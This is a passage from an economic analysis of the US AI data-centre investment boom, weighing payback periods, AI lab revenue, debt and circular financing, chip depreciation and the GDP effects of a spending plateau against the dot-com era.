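The United States also made many of its own computers in the 1990s, and it was getting much better at making them. BEA calculates that computer and electronics manufacturing accounted for over a quarter of the country's TFP growth between 1997 and 2024, though it made up only about 1.5% of the economy. Most AI servers are imported, so the efficiency gains from making them mostly occur in other countries. Computer prices were also falling fast in the 1990s, so each dollar bought more every year, but prices are now rising.

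Productivity gains from the current boom therefore depend more on what users do with the machines. Those gains may still be large, but the US can't count on gains from making computers, which contributed to the 1990s productivity revival.

Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, reports that output per hour grew about 2% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, only slightly faster than its trend from 2004 to 2019. That trend equalled the one from 1984 to 1996, just before the computer-driven revival in productivity growth. There was no more evidence of a coming boom in 1996 than in mid-2026, which is a reason not to read too much into ordinary figures.

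### The one-year payback

Data centres can add to GDP through the computing their owners sell, as well as by raising productivity in other industries. Carpinelli and colleagues argue that these sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. They assume that data centres are full, that most of the computing goes to final users such as consumers, governments and foreign customers, and that a new data centre earns back its cost in about a year, which means its annual sales roughly equal its cost.

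The payback estimate uses their $4.5 million rack of AI servers, which holds 72 Nvidia chips and costs about $190,000 a year to run. The cheapest of the three cloud companies they checked in October 2025 charged $756 an hour, or $6.62 million a year. So, in millions of dollars:

payback in years = 4.5 ÷ (6.62 × share of time rented × (1 − discount) − 0.19)

If the rack is always rented out at the full list price, the payback period is about eight months. The paper rounds this up to a year because its calculation leaves out some costs, such as management software, and because large customers pay less than the list price.

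| Share of time rented | Discount from list price | Income after running costs | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $6.4 million | 8 months |
| 80% | None | $5.1 million | 11 months |
| 80% | 40% | $3.0 million | 18 months |
| 60% | 60% | $1.4 million | 3.2 years |

A rack has to bring in about 71% of its list price to pay for itself in a year. That is possible while computing is scarce, but big AI labs rent most of their capacity on long contracts whose prices are private. A payback period of one to two years seems a safer assumption, and it would lengthen quickly if demand weakened, because discounts and idle racks tend to occur at the same time.

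Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI computing used in the US was worth $129 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. Companies invested roughly $135 billion in 2025 in data-centre buildings and above-trend spending on computers, which suggests the investment pays for itself in about a year. This is only a partial check, because the estimate is based on what the computing would rent for, not what customers paid.

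The inference from sales to GDP is weaker. Data-centre investment is about $290 billion a year, so a one-year payback would mean new sales of about the same amount, or 0.9% of GDP. Sales to final users add to GDP in full, but computing that a business rents is an intermediate input and adds to GDP only if the business produces more. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on how sales divide between final users and businesses, and they assume that final users buy a large share because few ordinary businesses use AI heavily yet. If final users bought a third, the direct gain would be about 0.3% of GDP.

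Foreign customers are the easiest final users to find in the statistics. Exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, were $82 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% from a year earlier. The increase was about $8 billion, or less than 0.03% of GDP.

A fast payback would also be visible in productivity growth. If each dollar of extra computers produced a dollar of new output a year, instead of 40 cents, the computers would have added nearly 0.6 points to productivity growth by mid-2026. Productivity grew 2.4% over the latest year, about the same as its average since 2019, so weakness elsewhere would have to be hiding an effect that large.

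The owner of a data centre can also recover its cost without anyone becoming more productive. An AI lab can pay its rent for years with investors' money while it looks for customers. Until those customers pay enough to cover what the lab's models cost to make, the rent shows only that someone is willing to fund the lab.

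## Judging whether it is a bubble

Investors who pay an AI lab's rent may be making a sensible bet or a foolish one. Investment is a bubble when it is too large for the revenue that people could reasonably expect when they spent the money. A bubble is easy to confuse with a boom that ruins its investors but leaves useful assets behind.

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. It lasts five years, and investors want a 10% return, so it has to earn about $2.6 billion a year after running costs. The table shows three possible outcomes in billions of dollars, with gains and losses in today's money.

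| | Worth to customers, a year | Rent, a year | Owners' gain or loss | Owners and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers need it and pay well | 4 | 3 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Customers need it, but competition cuts rents | 4 | 1.5 | −4.3 | +5.2 |
| Customers have little use for it | 1 | 1 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

Only the last case wastes money. When competition cuts rents, the owners lose $4.3 billion but customers gain more than twice as much. Whether that case was a bubble depends on whether the owners should have seen the price war coming. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that competition could shrink AI companies' profit margins and cause an abrupt fall in markets "even if productivity gains are realized".

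So the evidence on productivity can't show by itself whether this is a bubble. Revenue, borrowing, idle capacity and how long the chips last are better indicators of whether the data centres' owners will get their money back.

### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

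Here are those figures next to the spending, in billions of dollars at annual rates.

| | |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, Q3 2026 | 68 |
| OpenAI's revenue, end of November 2026 | about 50 |
| Cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, year to Q3 2025 | about 350 |
| US data-centre investment above trend, Q3 2026 | about 350 |
| Worldwide capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, Q3 2026 | more than 840 |

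The revenue lines can't be added together because some money would be counted twice. If a customer pays a lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $60 for computing, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the customer paid only $100. The cloud figure, from Carpinelli and colleagues, also includes ordinary web hosting and databases, which they think still bring in most of the money. The companies don't report AI revenue separately.

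OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the widely reported $70 billion for OpenAI in September included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts. Comparing that figure with November's $50 billion would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's revenue had collapsed.

Comparing one year's revenue with one year's capex makes the boom look worse than it is, because a server earns money for several years. A fairer test asks how much new revenue each year of spending has to bring in. The US figure of $350 billion consists of roughly $260 billion of computers and $90 billion of buildings. If a dollar of computers has to earn 40 cents in its first year, as in the productivity calculation, and a dollar of buildings about 12 cents, then:

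260 × 0.40 + 90 × 0.12 ≈ $115 billion a year, after running costs

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $62 billion over the year to the third quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, so its annualized revenue rose by roughly $26 billion. The two increases total $88 billion, or about three-quarters of the target.

This comparison could err in either direction. The labs have to pay for staff and electricity out of their revenue, and some of it pays for machines abroad. But the $88 billion excludes what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI, for example in search and advertising. On these numbers, the boom is not obviously a bubble as long as revenue keeps growing by a similar amount every year. So two flat months at OpenAI matter, though two months is a short time.

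It also matters who is paying the labs' bills. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, and customers covered 48% of them. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, so its customers covered about 97%. (Anthropic's net loss was far bigger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes and says little about demand.)

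Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would pass $300 billion a year by late 2027, and the commitments would look manageable. At 10% a quarter, it would be about $100 billion a year by then. The optimistic and pessimistic readings of the commitments differ in how fast they assume revenue will grow, and quarterly growth had already slowed to 47% from 144% the quarter before.

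### Borrowing

A company that builds data centres out of its own profits can lose the money and hurt only its shareholders, but if it borrows, its lenders can lose money too.

Until recently, the largest technology companies funded their investment mostly with their own cash. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected planned spending to outgrow that cash, with private credit (loans from private investment funds) filling more of the gap. Their paper, *Financing the AI boom*, was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. By October, Eren (2026), in the BIS publication *Building AI on credit*, described a rising share of spending financed by long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

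In a typical arrangement of that kind, a separate company borrows from a private credit fund, builds a data centre and rents it to a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler promises years of rent, but the loan isn't on its balance sheet. Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reports that BIS officials are concerned this is increasing the exposure of insurers and private credit funds to hyperscalers.

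The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reports an earlier Bank figure of about $450 billion of AI debt issued this year, which is higher, probably because it covers more kinds of borrower.

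The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Bonds worth $305 billion would cover about two-fifths of that, or less if the Bank's group includes other companies such as Oracle. Most of the money still seems to come from profits, which is reassuring. But it is worrying that the four companies' capex grew 84% over the year to the third quarter, while hyperscalers' bond sales more than doubled.

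Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. In the IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reviewed 14 of these circular deals made since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

The average deal therefore had $21 billion of equity, $46 billion of debt and $100 billion of promised revenue. If the customer, such as an AI lab, can pay only half of what it promised, revenue falls to $50 billion. That barely covers the debt before interest and electricity costs, and the $21 billion stake in the lab also loses most of its value. Jason Wu of the IMF has called this kind of risk a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

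The sales in circular deals are real, since the suppliers deliver chips and the labs use them. A chip maker may know more about a lab's prospects than any bank does, so its willingness to invest is some evidence that the lab is sound. But the deals make revenue forecasts less informative, because part of the promised revenue depends on money that the suppliers put in. An analyst should count that part separately from revenue that customers outside the industry have promised.

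Aldasoro and colleagues point to another sign of tension: AI companies' share prices have run far ahead of their bond prices. Both markets could be right, because shareholders' gains have no upper limit if AI succeeds, while lenders earn the same interest however well it goes. A technology with a large upside and a real chance of failure could therefore produce both high share prices and cautious lenders.

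### Idle capacity

Carpinelli and colleagues report that new data centres were close to full at the end of 2025, with demand still exceeding supply. Computer prices were rising at a 13.1% annual rate by the third quarter of 2026, and electrical equipment was taking most of a year to arrive. None of this looks like a glut, in which prices would be falling.

Demand has also spread quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that more than a billion people were using generative AI three years after ChatGPT appeared, while the internet took about 15 years to reach a comparable share of people. In August 2025, 55% of Americans said in a St. Louis Fed survey that they used AI (cited in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*).

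Full data centres are weaker evidence against a bubble than they seem, because investors are paying for some of the demand. Capacity could stay full until that funding stops.

The capacity test is also a poor guide to the future because a large campus takes about two years to build, so companies are now building for demand in late 2028. If demand doubles every year until then, it will be four times as high as today. If it grows 20% a year, it will be 1.44 times as high, and a company that built for the faster growth would be using 36% of its machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly said that after two years of roughly 1,000% annual growth, nobody can usefully forecast the next year.

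Carpinelli and colleagues argue that building too little is dangerous as well. A lab without enough computing has to send users to weaker models, limit their use at busy times or charge more, and each of those can drive customers to a rival. Every company therefore has a reason to build more than it expects to need, so the industry as a whole can overbuild even if each company behaves sensibly.

### How long the chips last

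Companies depreciate servers, meaning they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them instead of subtracting it all from profit in the year of purchase. Large cloud companies have recently assumed that servers last around five or six years, but critics think three is closer to the truth for AI chips.

Take a cloud company that buys $60 billion of servers every year. Each batch brings in $25 billion a year after running costs.

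| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before depreciation | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| **Six-year life** | | | |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Profit | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Net investment | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| **Three-year life** | | | |
| Depreciation | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Profit | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Net investment | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Net investment is the company's spending minus depreciation, so it measures how much the stock of working machines is growing. If servers last three years, then by the third year the company is still spending $60 billion but only replacing worn-out servers.

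With the same machines and customers, profit is three times as high if the company assumes its servers last six years instead of three. If they actually last three, the company will have reported $90 billion of profit over that time instead of $30 billion. It then has to write off the $60 billion difference, probably all at once and probably when business is already bad.

GDP is the same whether equipment has a short or long life, but net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, is lower when the life is shorter. A boom in short-lived equipment therefore adds less to the country's wealth than its contribution to GDP growth suggests.

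The revenue test also depends on how long the chips last. The 40 cents that a dollar of computers had to earn is about right for a three-year life with a 10% return. Over six years, the figure falls to 23 cents, and the new revenue needed falls from $115 billion to about $70 billion. The two labs' $88 billion increase would exceed the lower amount but fall short of the higher one.

Carpinelli and colleagues give arguments for and against worrying about how quickly AI chips age. Heat may wear the chips out early, and new models make old ones obsolete. But owners can move older chips to less demanding work, as they already do with other computers, and the payback time is short enough that many machines may have earned back their cost before they age.

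The price of a unit of AI computing fell about 23% in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey's figures. If it kept falling that fast, a server's rent would drop to 46% of its original level after three years and 21% after six. The server would earn 69% of its six-year income in the first three years, but companies would usually have written off only half its cost by then. They could therefore be overstating their early profits even if the chips run for six years. Rising computer prices in 2026 weaken this argument, because a shortage makes old chips more valuable.

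Despite the arguments for a longer useful life, the machines still need replacing often, even if they pay for themselves quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues expect this to hold down the cash that companies can pay out to shareholders.

### The dot-com boom

The last comparable boom in technology spending was in the late 1990s, when companies bought computers for the new internet and telecoms firms laid cable for traffic that mostly hadn't arrived. Spending on computers was about 1% of GDP in early 2000 and about 1.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Wells also finds that AI investment has passed the dot-com boom in dollars and relative to GDP. The computer figures don't cover all of the late-1990s boom, because much of the telecoms money went into cables and switches.

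US shares look less overvalued than they did in the dot-com episode. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimated in January that their possible overvaluation was about half as large as it was then, because companies' profits had grown along with their share prices.

This argument works well for companies whose customers are outside the AI industry, but it's weaker for the industry's suppliers, whose profits come from the boom itself. When a hyperscaler spends $40,000 on a chip, Nvidia books most of that as profit straight away, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over years. The two companies' combined profits therefore rise before anyone has used the chip, and they would fall just as quickly if orders stopped.

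Fibre-optic cable was the main asset to survive the telecoms crash. Many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt, but the cable lasts for decades, and it later carried broadband traffic at lower prices than its builders had wanted. Chips don't last that long. In the cost breakdown by Carpinelli and colleagues, the server rack is 67% of the cost of a data centre. Land, the building and the electrical systems, which could serve a second generation of machines, are about 20%.

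An AI crash would therefore leave fewer useful assets per dollar invested than the telecoms crash did. Cheap second-hand chips would still help buyers, but only for a few years. Knowledge of how to use the machines might last longer, as it seems to have after 2000.

### What officials have said in 2026, and the replies

Official warnings have sharpened during the year. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the risks "appear moderate". In June, the BIS described AI capex, circular financing and poorly disclosed asset pledges as risks to the whole financial system. It also drew a comparison with 2008, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu named a market correction driven by AI as one of three rising risks, alongside government bond yields and cyberattacks.

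In November, the Bank of England still found share prices high on some measures, even though they had just fallen sharply on worries about AI companies, according to 信報's Chinese-language report *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). The Bank was also concerned that AI financing had become so complex, circular and opaque that trouble in one area could easily spread to another.

These institutions are describing what would happen if investors turned out to be wrong, without saying that they are. Central banks have a duty to worry about unlikely disasters, so their warnings are better evidence of how much damage a crash would do than of how likely one is. The change in tone since January is more informative, because borrowing has changed while the institutions' duty has stayed the same.

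The strongest argument against a bubble is that the revenue is arriving. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which no one making a plausible case for a bubble in 2025 would have predicted. Carpinelli and colleagues' January argument about full capacity and fast payback has held up reasonably well.

A second reply is that the gains might be very large. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (June 2026) discusses AI systems that could eventually improve themselves and produce new ideas, which would lift a basic limit on long-run growth. If investors give that even a modest probability, very high spending can be rational although the most likely outcome is a loss. The argument is sound, but it's hard to test and could justify almost any amount of spending. It also leaves open which companies would collect the gains, and the table at the start of this section shows how customers can end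 up with all of them.

### What a plateau would do to GDP growth

Data-centre spending adds to GDP growth only when it rises, so growth would slow even if spending just levelled off. Suppose the economy is $33 trillion and data-centre investment rises from $200 billion to $350 billion in a year. That increase adds about 0.45 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. If investment then stays at $350 billion, it adds nothing to growth the next year, although companies are building as much as before.

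Brandsaas and colleagues calculated investment and its contribution to GDP growth in 2027 under three scenarios. The scenarios differ in how many new data centres developers plan after September 2025, compared with the average pace since the start of 2024. Investment is for the fourth quarter, in billions of dollars at an annual rate, and the contributions are percentage points of growth in current-dollar GDP over the year.

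| New plans | Investment, 2026 | Investment, 2027 | Contribution in 2026 | Contribution in 2027 | 2027, after imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the recent pace | 413 | 357 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| The same pace | 464 | 612 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Twice the pace | 526 | 921 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.53 |

In the lowest scenario, investment falls by 14% and stays at about twice its 2025 level. But its contribution to growth drops from +0.75 to −0.17 percentage points, which lowers growth by 0.9 points before accounting for imports. In the middle scenario, the contribution halves even though investment rises by almost a third. To contribute as much to growth each year, investment has to rise by the same dollar amount each year, and by more as the economy grows.

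Spending in the lowest scenario holds up because developers finish projects they have already planned. A sudden loss of confidence could reduce spending further, since developers would cancel some of those projects. Any fall could also come later than 2027, because actual investment has been running about three months behind the forecast.

In a much harsher case, investment would fall back to the $60 billion of late 2024. That would be a drop of $290 billion, or almost 0.9% of GDP. After subtracting imports, the direct loss would be about 0.4% of GDP if 44% of the spending is domestic, and a little over 0.2% if 28% is.

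Imports soften the fall because the country stops buying foreign servers, so much of the lost production is in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. In the second quarter of 2026, business investment grew at a 9% rate and added roughly 1.2 percentage points to GDP growth, while imports subtracted nearly 1.7 points, partly because of chips and other AI products, according to *'The economy is increasingly reliant on AI gains'* (Wiseman, 2026). In a slump, much of that subtraction would disappear too.

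How much the drop in imports softens the fall depends on what companies cancel first. If they finish their buildings and leave them half empty, most of the lost spending would have gone to imports, but if they stop building, most of the loss falls on American construction workers and electrical contractors.

A fall in share prices would probably do more damage than lost construction. If a crash wiped out the roughly $13 trillion of household wealth that the AI companies may account for, and people cut spending by 1.5 to 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, consumer spending would fall by $195 billion to $350 billion a year, or 0.6% to 1.1% of GDP. Lower imports would offset much less of this than of the lost construction, because households buy mostly domestic goods and services. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics told Wiseman that the economy "remains sensitive to a sudden reversal of optimism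 on AI".

Builders, electricity and loans would be cheaper for everyone else, and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, which would help offset this. But Vamvakidis and Wu point out that governments would have less room to help than in past downturns, because debt is high and inflation is picking up again. Banks are also a little weaker. In the IMF's stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

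The IMF's October forecast has the US economy growing 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, even though it assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). An earlier IMF scenario, in which AI share prices fall moderately and credit tightens, lowers global growth by 0.4 percentage points.
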